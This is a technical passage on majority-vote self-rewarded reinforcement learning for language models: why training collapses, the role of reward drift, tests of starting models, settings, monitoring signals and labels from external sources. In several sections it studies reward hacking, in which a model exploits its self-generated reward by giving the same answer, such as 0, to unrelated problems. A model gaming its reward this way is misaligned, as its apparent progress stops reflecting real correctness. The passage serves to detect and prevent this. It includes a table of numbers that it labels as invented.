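Together, the two theories suggest that collapse begins when errors become shared across problems. While the wrong answers differ between problems, their errors largely cancel. If the model starts to favour 0 whatever the problem, 0 wins the vote on more and more problems, and the errors all push the model in the same direction. Larger batches then stop helping, and each step makes the model favour 0 more. This is an inference, because nobody has yet measured the alignment of errors through a collapse.

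Some evidence from language models fits this. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, counted the distinct final answers in each batch during majority-vote training. The number fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer across whole batches. Training stayed stable when they excluded the final answer's tokens from the update. But they also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a reward proportional to each answer's share, so the exclusion may not fully explain the stability.

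Wilson and colleagues measured this most directly, by comparing the errors at steps 3 to 11 of their run. Errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for ground-truth updates. Over $T$ steps, the sum of the errors grew roughly as $T^{0.59}$, slightly faster than the $T^{0.54}$ expected if they had no consistent direction. The errors therefore shared a small component early in the run. It is unknown whether this component grows into a collapse, and nine steps are too few to extrapolate from.

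Repeating the measurement at regular checkpoints in a run that collapses would test the inference. If the errors align before accuracy falls, the alignment could be the cause, but if they align only afterwards, it is more likely a symptom.

### Reward drift over a run

The votes come from the model being trained, so the quality of the reward changes as the model changes. Reward drift occurs when these changes cause the reward to lose its connection to correctness.

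Reward accuracy can start to fall before any label gets worse. In the lucky-hit group with two votes for a wrong label, reward accuracy is 75%. After lock-in on that label, all eight rollouts give the wrong answer and receive a reward of 1, so reward accuracy is 0% even though the label has not changed. In Zuo and colleagues' run on AIME 2024, lock-in alone would lower reward accuracy from 92% to the initial label accuracy of 37%.

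A fall in label accuracy is more serious, because it means the majority answer has changed from right to wrong on some problems. If the same answer becomes the majority on every problem, label accuracy falls to the share of problems for which that answer is right.

In Wilson and colleagues' short runs, the gap between the majority-vote reward and actual accuracy on the training problems grew from 9 to 15 points when the model was trained on the majority-vote reward. It stayed at 9 to 10 points when the model was trained on ground truth.

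Freezing the votes does not necessarily prevent collapse. He et al. sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards, and made 1,024 updates from those rollouts. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero. This was an extreme test, because each update used one problem and later updates used rollouts from a much earlier version of the model, so it can't show how much of an ordinary collapse is due to drift.

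### How safe are small test-time runs?

He and colleagues describe test-time training on small sets as a safe application of self-generated rewards. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that voting on a few dozen problems does not lead to a general collapse. Individual problems can still get worse, as Lin and colleagues found when they counted degraded problems. In Ding's model, small sets escape collapse because each problem settles quickly, but this also leaves a wrong majority less time to change.

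In the run on 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong, the model improved on other tests, but its majority votes on those problems stayed wrong. That may be acceptable if the goal is a better model in general, but in test-time training, the training problems are the ones that need answers.

Test-time sets are also not always small. MATH-500 is close in size to the smallest set on which He and colleagues saw collapse. Collapse at that size is not inevitable, since Lin and colleagues' models scored higher on MATH-500 after training on it. But a stable run on 40 problems gives little reason to expect that a run on 500 will also be stable.

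## Judging whether the starting model can sustain training

Training with the same majority-vote reward can stay stable for hundreds of steps on one model and collapse within forty on another. Much of the difference comes from how well the model handles the training problems at the start, so the risk of collapse can be partly measured before a long run.

### Base models and fine-tuned models

He and colleagues trained two pairs of models on the DAPO problems with majority voting. Each pair had a base model and a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written responses.

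| Starting model | Type | Outcome under voting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fine-tuned on long reasoning | Reward accuracy above 80% throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | Collapse by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Fine-tuned | Early gains, then a later collapse |

Fine-tuning helped in both families, but comparing the two Qwen models probably overstates its effect. DeepSeek built its model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so that model differs from Qwen2.5-1.5B in mathematical pretraining as well as fine-tuning. In the cleaner comparison, between the two Llama models, fine-tuning only delayed the collapse.

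A weak model can fail because its votes contain almost nothing correct to reinforce. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 and tested them on MATH-500:

| Model size | Before training | Majority vote | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.4% | 0.0% | 33.8% |
| 1.5B | 3.8% | 53.6% | 57.4% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
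| 7B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

Early in training, the smallest model often produced no correct rollout for a problem, so the vote could only promote a wrong answer.

A model's initial score is a poor predictor of whether its training will collapse. The 1.5B model started at 3.8% and trained well, while the 0.5B model started at 23.4% and collapsed. Answer format almost certainly explains the 1.5B model's low initial score, since the model scored 55.26% on GSM8K before training.

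A model that cannot sustain training on one problem set may be able to on an easier one. When Roy and colleagues trained the 0.5B model on the easiest two of five difficulty levels, it did much better than when they added harder problems, and it nearly collapsed once they included level four. They raised its MATH-500 score to 32.8% by starting with easy problems, adding generated ones and skipping any group in which no two rollouts agreed. They made these changes together, so it isn't clear how much the order of the problems contributed.

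### Family, size and mathematical training

He et al. also compared eleven Qwen and Llama models trained with majority-vote rewards. All the Llama models eventually collapsed, first the base model, then the mathematics-trained, fine-tuned and instruction-tuned ones. Among the Qwen2.5 models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the mathematics-trained and reasoning-tuned versions stayed stable, while the majority-vote reward of the base and instruction-tuned versions reached its maximum by step 180. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have helped Llama more than Qwen. The newer Qwen3 models were more stable than the corresponding Qwen2.5 models.

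Model size had no consistent effect on how long training lasted before collapse. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3B mathematics-trained Llama outlasted its 8B version by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards. But in their other experiments Qwen3-8B-Base outlasted Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and Roy's smallest model was the only one that collapsed under voting. The evidence for choosing a smaller model to get a longer run is therefore weak.

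### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to choose between models. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. To measure it:

1. Train each candidate with majority voting on the same problems and with the same settings. He and colleagues used the DAPO problems and eight rollouts per problem.
2. For a faster result, update the model after every problem instead of once per batch.
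3. Record the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, and rank the candidates by this step.

The intended use is to predict how much a model will gain from training on correct answers. He and colleagues tested this on seven models, using their default settings with one update per batch:

| Starting model | Collapse step | Ground-truth gain on AIME 2024 (points) | pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) |
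|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 | 6.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

The collapse step ranks the models in almost the same order as the ground-truth gain, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the pass@k gap in the last column. But the comparison covers only seven models, five of them from the Qwen family. Solving one more AIME problem in 256 attempts also moves the pass@k gap by 3.33 points. The results support using the collapse step to separate strong candidates from weak ones, but they hardly show that it beats pass@k in general.

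In the table, the reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B falls below 1% at step 160, sooner than that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. This value is also hard to reconcile with the eleven-model comparison, in which the math model stayed stable under voting.

### The faster version and its cost

When updated after every problem, the seven models collapsed at steps 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195. He and colleagues say that the ranking stays relatively stable, but they do not say which value belongs to which model. If the values follow the table's order, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B drops from 160 steps to 19, and the faster test can no longer distinguish it from the two weakest models. Qwen3-1.7B-Base would then collapse at step 172, although in their tuning experiments they report that it collapses within 20 steps when updated after every problem.

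They calculate that the faster version needs 5.6 times fewer tokens than ground-truth training:

- Ground truth: 7,000 tokens × 8 rollouts × 17,000 problems × 7 models = 6.66 billion tokens
- Model Collapse Step: 7,000 tokens × 8 rollouts × 662 steps × 32 problems per step = 1.19 billion tokens

The 662 steps are the sum of the seven values. The default batch in the experiments has 64 problems, not 32, and if the collapse runs used that default, the saving is only 2.8-fold. With one update per batch, the seven runs took 1,363 steps, or about 4.9 billion tokens, which saves only about a quarter. Qwen3-8B-Base took 383 steps to collapse, longer than the single pass of about 270 steps that the test was supposed to replace. The test therefore takes less compute to reject a weak model than to confirm a strong one.

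### Does the test need correct answers?

According to He and colleagues, the Model Collapse Step needs no correct answers, but their formula for reward accuracy includes each rollout's ground-truth reward. Computing the step therefore requires an answer key, even though training the model does not. The summary slide of an April 2026 talk on their work repeats the claims about accuracy and efficiency but omits the claim that the step needs no correct answers.

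The labelled set cannot be very small either, because Qwen3-1.7B-Base did not collapse when trained on 128 problems or fewer. A practical alternative is to mix a few hundred labelled problems into a larger unlabelled set and compute reward accuracy on the labelled ones.

The 1% threshold can also make collapse appear later than it happened. Once a model gives the same answer to every problem, reward accuracy equals the share of problems for which that answer is right. In a batch of 64, one such problem keeps reward accuracy at 1.6%. If the answer is right for 2% of all problems, only about 27% of batches will fall below the threshold, so the recorded step will typically be a few steps late. This hardly matters when comparing collapses at steps 40 and 280, but it could reorder models that collapse at steps 14, 19 and 22. A threshold of 5% or 10% would be less sensitive to these chance matches.

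### What pass@k can predict

Pass@k also needs questions with known answers, but it requires no training. Its main weakness is that a model can score well by guessing. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. As He and colleagues argue, this makes pass@k useless for choosing between models on multiple-choice tests. Guessing is only a minor concern, however, for mathematics problems with open answers.

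*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) gives more support to pass@k. It applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and found that models with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards. This doesn't contradict He and colleagues, who were predicting the size of the gain, because a model can have high pass@k both before and after training but gain little.

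Predicting which individual problems will improve is harder. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), the best signal from the untrained model correlated only 0.36 with the gains on individual problems for one base model and 0.17 for another. The gains of an existing trained version of the same base model were a better predictor. If such a version is available, it is worth sampling both models a few dozen times per problem.

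### How quickly the reward saturates

Rahman and colleagues looked for predictors in training on correct answers. They trained each model on only eight problems, chosen so that the model solved each one at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. They defined the saturation step as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its peak for the run.

| Starting model | Saturation step, mathematics | Saturation step, science | MATH-500 gain by saturation, mathematics (points) |
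|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 268 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 161 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 61 | 10.8 |

Rahman and colleagues interpret fast saturation as memorising the training problems and slow saturation as learning something more general. The contrast with Llama fits this interpretation, but Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated much sooner than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and still gained slightly more on MATH-500. An appendix table lists the gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B as 42.6 points. Better answer formatting and leaked test problems may also inflate the Qwen gains, and the Llama model was the only one of the three with instruction tuning.

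Their experiment with wrong labels is more directly relevant to voting. They replaced the correct answer to some training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer, as voting does when the majority is wrong. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels wrong. The Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every error rate, so it learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones. However, these labels stayed fixed, whereas a voting model can produce new errors as it changes.

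When Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answers with majority votes over 16 responses, training stayed stable only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics. The same model also improved on science, but Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed there, and Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose.

The stable run lasted about 500 steps, so the model might still collapse in a longer one. Still, it lasted much longer than He and colleagues' run, in which the same model collapsed at step 160. Rahman and colleagues had removed problems that the model never solved, and they used a small KL penalty and a shorter response limit. Any of these could explain the difference. The step at which a model collapses in one run therefore may not apply to a run with different problems or settings.

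### Faithful reasoning and varied reasoning

The slow-saturating models also differed in how well their reasoning supported their answers. Rahman and colleagues call a response faithful if its working justifies the final answer, even if the answer is wrong. They had OpenAI's o3 model grade 16 responses to each of eight problems at several points in training. On mathematics, the Llama model gave far more correct answers that its working did not support.

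Faithfulness is plausibly linked to collapse. If a model's final answer depends on its working, the model cannot easily start answering 0 to everything without changing the working too. In the science model that answered 0 after correct working, the answer no longer depended on the working. But nobody has tested across a range of models whether higher faithfulness at the start delays collapse.

The measure also has limits. On science, nearly all the models scored high, so faithfulness alone did not separate them. o3 agreed fairly well with two other AI judges, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), but this check covered only a small sample of responses from one model. The human check was also small.

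Diversity by itself was misleading, because Llama's responses to the training problems were more varied than Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues grouped the responses to each problem by their line of reasoning and calculated

$$D = \frac{e^{H} - 1}{K - 1}$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $H$ is the entropy of their shares. This score measures how evenly the responses are spread, not how many approaches there are. Sixteen responses divided evenly between two approaches score 1, and so do sixteen divided evenly among eight. The finding that diversity does not predict success may therefore partly reflect the choice of score. When Rahman and colleagues counted only faithful responses, the score did pick out the best model in all three subjects they tested.

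Very low output diversity may still be a warning sign. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that overtrained checkpoints with less varied outputs do poorly under GRPO, and recommends checking entropy before training. This evidence compares checkpoints of the same model, where entropy is easier to interpret than across model families.

### Preparing a model by fine-tuning

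Rahman and colleagues then tried to repair Llama-3.2-3B. They continued the pretraining of one copy of the base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another as it was. They fine-tuned each on 43,500 problems, either with full reasoning traces or with only the final written solutions. Under majority voting, the results were:

| Preparation | Outcome on mathematics |
|---|---|
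| Standard instruction-tuned model | Flat or falling |
| Solutions only | Flat or falling |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gains |
| More pretraining, then solutions only | No substantial gain |
| More pretraining, then reasoning traces | Largest gains |

Fine-tuning on about one billion tokens of reasoning traces helped by itself, while 52 billion tokens of extra pretraining followed by fine-tuning on solutions alone did not, so the amount of training does not explain the benefit. The reasoning traces made the model more faithful, but they also changed the length and style of its responses, so the experiment does not isolate faithfulness as the cause.

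The repair also requires known correct answers, because Rahman and colleagues kept only traces that ended in the correct answer. This is a small obstacle in mathematics, which has large public collections of problems with answers. In a field without such a collection, the shortage of answers that led someone to use self-rewarded training would also prevent this repair.

Further fine-tuning can raise a model's score but make it a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs from three checkpoints of a 30B model, taken after one, eight and 16 passes of fine-tuning. The runs from the first and last checkpoints collapsed, although the last had a higher pass@1 than the middle one. These runs involved tool use and rewards for correct outcomes, so the best number of passes may be different when rewards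 are based on voting. Still, the result is a good reason to try several checkpoints instead of taking the one with the highest score.

### What to measure before a long run

A few hundred labelled problems similar to the training set are enough for most of the useful checks. With 200 problems, the standard error of an accuracy figure is at most about 3.5 points. Sample at least 16 responses per problem at the temperature planned for training, then measure:

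- **Readable answers.** If many responses have no readable answer, fix the prompt or fine-tune for format first. Otherwise, the early gains will mostly come from format.
- **Majority-vote accuracy minus pass@1.** This is roughly what sharpening can add. If the difference is close to zero, there is little reason to train on votes.
- **Accuracy at different levels of agreement.** Majorities of 80% should be right much more often than majorities of 30%. If they are not, agreement is a poor reward for this model.
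- **Problems with no correct response.** If there are many, use easier problems or a stronger model.
- **The most common answers across unrelated problems.** A model that already gives 0 or 1 too often has a head start towards the constant-answer exploit.
- **Whether the working supports the answer.** Reading 50 responses is enough to reveal a serious problem.

None of these has a validated cut-off, so they work best for comparing candidates. After that, the most direct test is a short voting run on the actual training problems, ideally alongside a model whose behaviour under the same settings is already known. A candidate that collapses within 40 steps is a poor choice, but one that survives 200 steps may still collapse later. According to Ding's theory, a model can start with confident answers to most problems and still collapse if its answers to enough of the others are nearly tied.

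## Settings, warning signs and when to stop

For a given model and reward, the training settings mostly change how soon a run goes wrong. He et al. varied four settings, one at a time, while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems. By default, they used a sampling temperature of 1.0, 64 problems per step in a single update, eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Each run made one pass through the problems, which took about 270 steps.

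| Setting | Values | Effect under majority voting | Effect under certainty rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 to 1.2 | Unstable labels at 0.6 and 0.8; at 1.2, longer stability but a lower peak | 1.2 delayed collapse, except that self-certainty did better at 1.0 |
| Mini-batch size | 1 to 64 | Collapse within 20 steps at 1; most stable at 64 | Same pattern, but self-certainty hardly changed |
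| KL weight | 0 or 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later, with noisier training | Little effect |
| Rollouts per problem | 4 to 32 | Collapse within 180 steps at 32 and 220 at 16; none in one pass at 8 or fewer | Faster collapse at 16 or more, but self-certainty stayed stable |

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Below 1, the model picks its likeliest tokens even more often than its own probabilities imply, so rollouts agree more and the votes become lopsided sooner. He et al. chose 1.0 for voting. They advise against the KL penalty because delaying collapse by 40 steps did not justify the extra memory and added instability.

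### Mini-batches and rollouts

Mini-batch size is the number of problems in each update, which can be smaller than the number in each step. With 64 problems per step and a mini-batch of 64, the model makes one update and then generates new rollouts. With a mini-batch of 1, it makes 64 updates from the same rollouts. By the last update, the model has changed 63 times since it cast the votes. He et al. attribute the rapid collapse to this staleness.

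There is probably a simpler cause as well. The optimisers normally used for language models change the weights by a roughly similar amount whether an update covers one problem or 64, so 64 updates can move the model much further than one. The tuning study kept the learning rate fixed, so it can't separate the two explanations. A lower learning rate is at least worth trying when several updates per step are needed.

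In Ding's simulations, increasing the number of problems per step from 8 to 128, with one update per step, only raised the critical size of the training set from 355 to 765 problems. A larger batch averages out more of the noise that starts a shared drift towards one answer, but the drift then grows exponentially, so a smaller start delays it only a little. When Ding raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, the critical size barely changed. These results come from a simplified model, not a language model.

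More rollouts speed up collapse, which is surprising because they also make each vote more reliable. He et al. say that more rollouts strengthen the majority signal, but the growth factor in their theory, $e^{1/\beta}$, doesn't depend on the number of rollouts. Two effects of sampling could explain the speedup. Larger groups pick the same leading answer more consistently, so fewer votes reinforce a different answer. They are also less often unanimous, and unanimous groups produce no update. If the leading answer has a 95% share, about 66% of groups of eight are unanimous, compared with 19% of groups of 32, so larger groups produce updates on nearly settled problems more often.

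He and colleagues then combined the choices that had stabilised training and extended the run, but it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes. No setting they tried prevented collapse permanently, though the same model lasted anywhere from under 20 steps to about 1,000 depending on the settings. That range doesn't support their conclusion, as stated, that the model's prior knowledge, not engineering, determines when collapse happens.

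### Stopping early

The simplest protection is to stop training before the collapse. When training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their answers, and used them to choose when to stop. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so the checkpoint they picked was close to the best on all of them. A small labelled set therefore seems to be enough to catch a general collapse, although this was one run and all the tests were in mathematics.

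Stopping at the peak means giving up much of the training data, which is a large drawback because plentiful unlabelled data is the main attraction of self-rewarded training. The peak came after 400 to 600 steps of 16 problems each, which used 37% to 55% of the DAPO set and left the other 45% to 63% unused.

Someone with 174 labelled problems could also train on them directly, and Rahman and colleagues got large gains from only eight. Early stopping should therefore be expected to beat a short ground-truth run on the same labels, but Shafayat and colleagues don't report that comparison.

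### Training on easier problems

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. They sampled 32 responses per problem from the starting model and ranked the problems in two ways, by the share of responses that were correct and by the share that agreed with the majority, which requires no answer key. With either ranking, training lasted three passes (about 1,090 steps) without collapsing, and accuracy came close to that of ground-truth training on the full set. Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable when trained on the same problems, even though they had been selected using the smaller model's responses.

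This is more encouraging than early stopping, because the runs continued well past the point where training on the full set had peaked. It does not test easy-first training, though, because the model never moved on to the harder problems. Shafayat and colleagues also do not report a run on a random third, which would show whether the difference came from using easier problems or fewer of them. The smaller number alone is an unlikely explanation, since He and colleagues saw collapse with 2,048 problems, although on another model.

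Judging by the training curves, the easy runs may have lasted because the majority-vote reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which left little disagreement to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues accept that the runs could still collapse with more training. Under Ding's theory, it should also help to start with problems on which the model is confident, or to train on small chunks, but Ding tested neither.

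### Which signals move first

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that a training log, however detailed, cannot show which rewarded responses are right if the reward is its only information about correctness. Signals computed without labels can still reveal strange behaviour, but they need to be checked against a labelled set.

| Signal | Needs labels | Timing | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
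| Flip rate | No | Falls before accuracy does | Also falls when answers settle correctly |
| Vote share | No | Rises throughout; a sudden jump comes with the fall | High on easy problems |
| KL divergence | No | A sudden jump comes with the fall | Rises slowly in healthy runs |
| One answer across problems | No | A small rise may come first; a large one comes with the fall | Some answers really are common |
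| Length and repetition | No | Order not established | Better reasoning can also change length |
| Reward accuracy | Yes | Can fall well before | Falls when wrong answers lock in, even if accuracy is rising |
| Label accuracy | Yes | Falls with accuracy | Small changes are often noise |
| Held-out pass@1 | Yes | Measures the fall itself | Small changes are often noise |

The flip rate (the share of majority answers that change) is the earliest warning sign supported by direct evidence. In the runs of Lin and colleagues, it fell before the accuracy curves of different models separated. The warning still comes too late to change the outcome on individual problems, because Hwang and colleagues found that which of two competing answers will win is usually decided well before the model settles on it.

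Part of the flip rate is also sampling noise. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* points out that a fragmented vote can change when the same model answers again. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, two groups of eight will have different majorities about 48% of the time, even with no training in between. A run that makes a single pass also sees each problem only once, so measuring flips requires repeating the vote on a fixed set of problems.

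A jump in vote share or KL divergence is a more useful warning sign than the level of either. Both jumped as accuracy fell in Shafayat and colleagues' full DAPO run, but a vote share of 0.9 was harmless on the easy problems. Token entropy is harder to interpret because it can move either way. It fell faster under voting than under ground truth in He and colleagues' main run, but Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model produced nearly random text, which has very high entropy.

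The spread of one answer across problems is the most specific sign of the constant-answer exploit. Ye and colleagues saw the number of distinct answers fall along with accuracy. A small rise in how often one answer appears should be visible before accuracy falls, because the exploit can affect a few percent of problems before its losses outweigh gains elsewhere. Nobody has measured how much warning this gives.

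### A monitoring procedure

No study has validated thresholds for these signals, so the numbers below are only starting points.

1. **Before training**, set aside about 200 labelled problems similar to the training set, plus a separate test for the end. Record every signal for the starting model. Vote twice on each problem without training, to measure how many majorities change by chance.
2. **At every step**, log what the training rollouts already provide: vote share, response length, the share of responses that reach the length limit, repetition, and the most common final answer across problems.
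3. **Every 20 steps**, sample eight rollouts for each labelled problem and save a checkpoint. The same rollouts give pass@1, label accuracy, reward accuracy, changed majorities and KL divergence.
4. **If any signal jumps**, repeat the labelled check immediately and read about 20 responses to unrelated problems.
5. **Stop** if pass@1 is clearly below its best value at two checks in a row, or immediately if one answer is spreading across unrelated problems.
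6. **Keep the checkpoint with the highest pass@1**, leaving out any saved after one answer began to spread across problems, and run the separate test once on it.

With 64 problems and eight rollouts per step, these checks generate about 16% as many rollouts as the training itself. Checking less often takes less compute but can miss the peak. *EvalStop* (2026) measured this trade-off on simulated training jobs that used a learned reward. Evaluating after every 5% of the planned run saved 24% of the compute, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

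If the run repeats a small training set, some of the labelled problems should be in that set, because held-out problems won't show whether the model has learned to repeat wrong answers to the problems it trains on.

### An invented log

The following numbers are invented. They describe a majority-vote run on the DAPO problems with 64 problems and eight rollouts per step. All the signals come from 200 held-out problems, and the table shows every second check.

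| Step | Vote share | Changed majorities | KL | Most common answer | Label accuracy | Reward accuracy | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | – | 0 | 2% | 46% | 76% | 37.6% |
| 40 | 62% | 34% | 0.01 | 2% | 50% | 73% | 44.0% |
| 80 | 70% | 25% | 0.02 | 2% | 52% | 70% | 47.5% |
| 120 | 76% | 18% | 0.03 | 3% | 53% | 68% | 49.5% |
| 160 | 81% | 13% | 0.04 | 5% | 52% | 64% | 49.7% |
| 200 | 84% | 16% | 0.06 | 11% | 49% | 59% | 47.6% |
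| 240 | 89% | 33% | 0.20 | 38% | 34% | 39% | 33.9% |
| 280 | 98% | 61% | 0.90 | 97% | 3% | 4% | 3.5% |

("Changed majorities" compares each row with the one above. "Most common answer" is the share of problems on which the most frequent majority answer won.)

Up to step 120, there is no reason to stop. Reward accuracy has fallen by eight points, but pass@1 is still rising, so the model is probably just giving more consistent answers, including wrong ones.

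At step 160, the same answer wins on ten problems, up from four originally. That could still be chance, but it justifies reading some responses. At step 200 it wins on 22. Pass@1 has fallen by only about two points, too small a drop to distinguish from noise with 200 problems, but it is hard to find a harmless explanation for so many identical answers to unrelated problems, so this is the point to stop. Someone who watched only pass@1 would probably continue until step 240.

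The flip rate falls until step 160 as the majority answer to each problem stabilizes, then rises again. Any collapse onto a single answer across problems must cause such a rise, because the majority answer has to change for most problems.

Step 120 is the checkpoint to keep because it has the highest pass@1 in the table before the common answer began to spread. Step 160 scores 0.2 points higher, but that difference is too small to be meaningful with 200 problems. By step 120, the run has used 7,680 problems, or 44% of the DAPO set.

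Stopping at step 200 instead of 240 saves compute but doesn't change which checkpoint is best, as long as the earlier ones have been kept. The warning signs matter more when there are no labelled problems. The last checkpoint before the common answer starts to spread is then a reasonable choice, which here would again be step 120 or one close to it. But this method works only when the model collapses onto one answer. It would not have detected the decline of Jin and colleagues' code models, whose responses became shorter and more repetitive.

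## Taking labels from outside the current model

A model that answers 0 to every problem gets a perfect majority-vote reward only because the labels come from its own answers. If the labels come from elsewhere, it gets a reward only on the few problems labeled 0. Researchers have taken labels from the starting model, from answers to a paraphrased problem, from a copy that lags behind the model in training, and from other models.

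### Labels from the starting model

The simplest approach is to hold the vote once, before training. Shafayat and colleagues sampled answers to the training problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, stored the answer that won the vote on each problem, and trained the model to match those answers, using fresh rollouts at each step. Training was much more stable than when the vote was repeated during training, and it reached similar accuracy. They concluded that updating the labels may not always help.

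He and colleagues' run with frozen votes did collapse, but it also reused old rollouts, which probably did more of the damage.

Fixed labels can't drift, but any errors in them remain throughout training. If the starting model's majority answer is wrong on 60% of the problems, 60% of the labels are wrong on every pass. The model can still become more accurate than its labels as long as errors on different problems cancel out, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts that self-generated labels will fail when training repeats the same problems until the label errors accumulate. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models tolerate fixed wrong labels much better than Llama models do.

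### Crossing labels between a problem and its paraphrase

The remedy of Zhang and colleagues, Co-rewarding, comes in three versions. In version I, a separate model, Qwen3-32B, first rewrites each problem with different wording and a different setting, with instructions to keep the mathematics and the answer the same. At each step, the model in training samples eight rollouts for the original and eight for the paraphrase. The majority answer to each then becomes the label for the other:

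$$r(y_i) = \mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y_i) = a'], \qquad r(y'_i) = \mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y'_i) = a]$$

Here $a$ is the majority answer to the original and $a'$ is the majority answer to the paraphrase. The update adds the objectives for the two groups.

Suppose again that the right answer is 12, and that the model favours 15 on the original but 12 on the paraphrase:

| Group | Rollouts | Label received | Advantage of 12 | Advantage of 15 |
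|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | three 12, five 15 | 12 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Paraphrase | six 12, two 15 | 15 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

Crossing corrects the original's label but makes the paraphrase's label wrong. It helps because neither majority can reinforce itself while the two disagree. Once both groups favour the same answer, crossing reinforces it just as ordinary voting does. Version I should therefore help with errors that depend on the wording, but not with errors that persist however the problem is worded.

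It also does not prevent the constant-answer exploit, since a model that answers 0 to both the original question and its paraphrase earns full reward each time. Version I stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on the DAPO problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases of MATH problems were more varied than those of DAPO problems. They had a larger model score the differences, and rewriting raised sentence complexity by 9.05% on MATH and 4.19% on DAPO. This may partly explain the different results on the two datasets, but the DAPO problems are also harder, and the DAPO runs lasted about 100 steps longer.

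The 32B model supplies no answers, but version I still depends on an outside model larger than any it trained. A smaller outside model may be enough. When Qwen3-8B wrote the paraphrases for training Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH, the GSM8K score fell only from 93.70% to 92.72%, and the AMC score rose slightly. With Qwen3-1.7B, the GSM8K score fell to 87.41%, but that model successfully rewrote only 2,060 of the 7,500 problems, so the training set was also much smaller.

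Much of the gain on GSM8K seems to come from having more problems, not from crossing the labels. Ordinary voting brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 89.76% on the originals alone and to 93.48% on originals and paraphrases together, almost as high as version I. On AMC, crossing added 1.5 points over ordinary voting on the combined set, which is well within the noise of an 83-problem test. The stronger argument for crossing is that it kept label accuracy stable on MATH, while under ordinary voting it fell sharply after an early peak.

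### A slowly updated teacher

Version II takes the labels from a second copy of the model, called the teacher. For each problem, the model in training (the student) samples eight rollouts and the teacher samples eight more. The teacher's majority answer is the label, and only the student's rollouts enter the update. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, writes the rule as

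$$\tilde\theta_k = \alpha_k\,\tilde\theta_{k-1} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the student's weights at step $k$ and $\tilde\theta_k$ for the teacher's. The update weight $\alpha_k$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 along a cosine curve, so the teacher moves more and more slowly. Over a run of $K$ steps, the schedule that fits these settings is

$$\alpha_k = \alpha_{\text{end}} - \frac{\alpha_{\text{end}} - \alpha_{\text{start}}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right)$$

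(The formula that Zhang and colleagues print has 1 in place of the first $\alpha_{\text{end}}$, which would make the teacher stop completely at the last step. Over runs as short as theirs, this makes almost no difference.)

The teacher can keep a student from settling on a wrong answer, but only while some of the student's rollouts still give the right one. If the student gives 15 five times and 12 three times while the teacher still votes for 12, the update favours 12. If all eight of the student's rollouts give 15, every reward is 0 and nothing changes.

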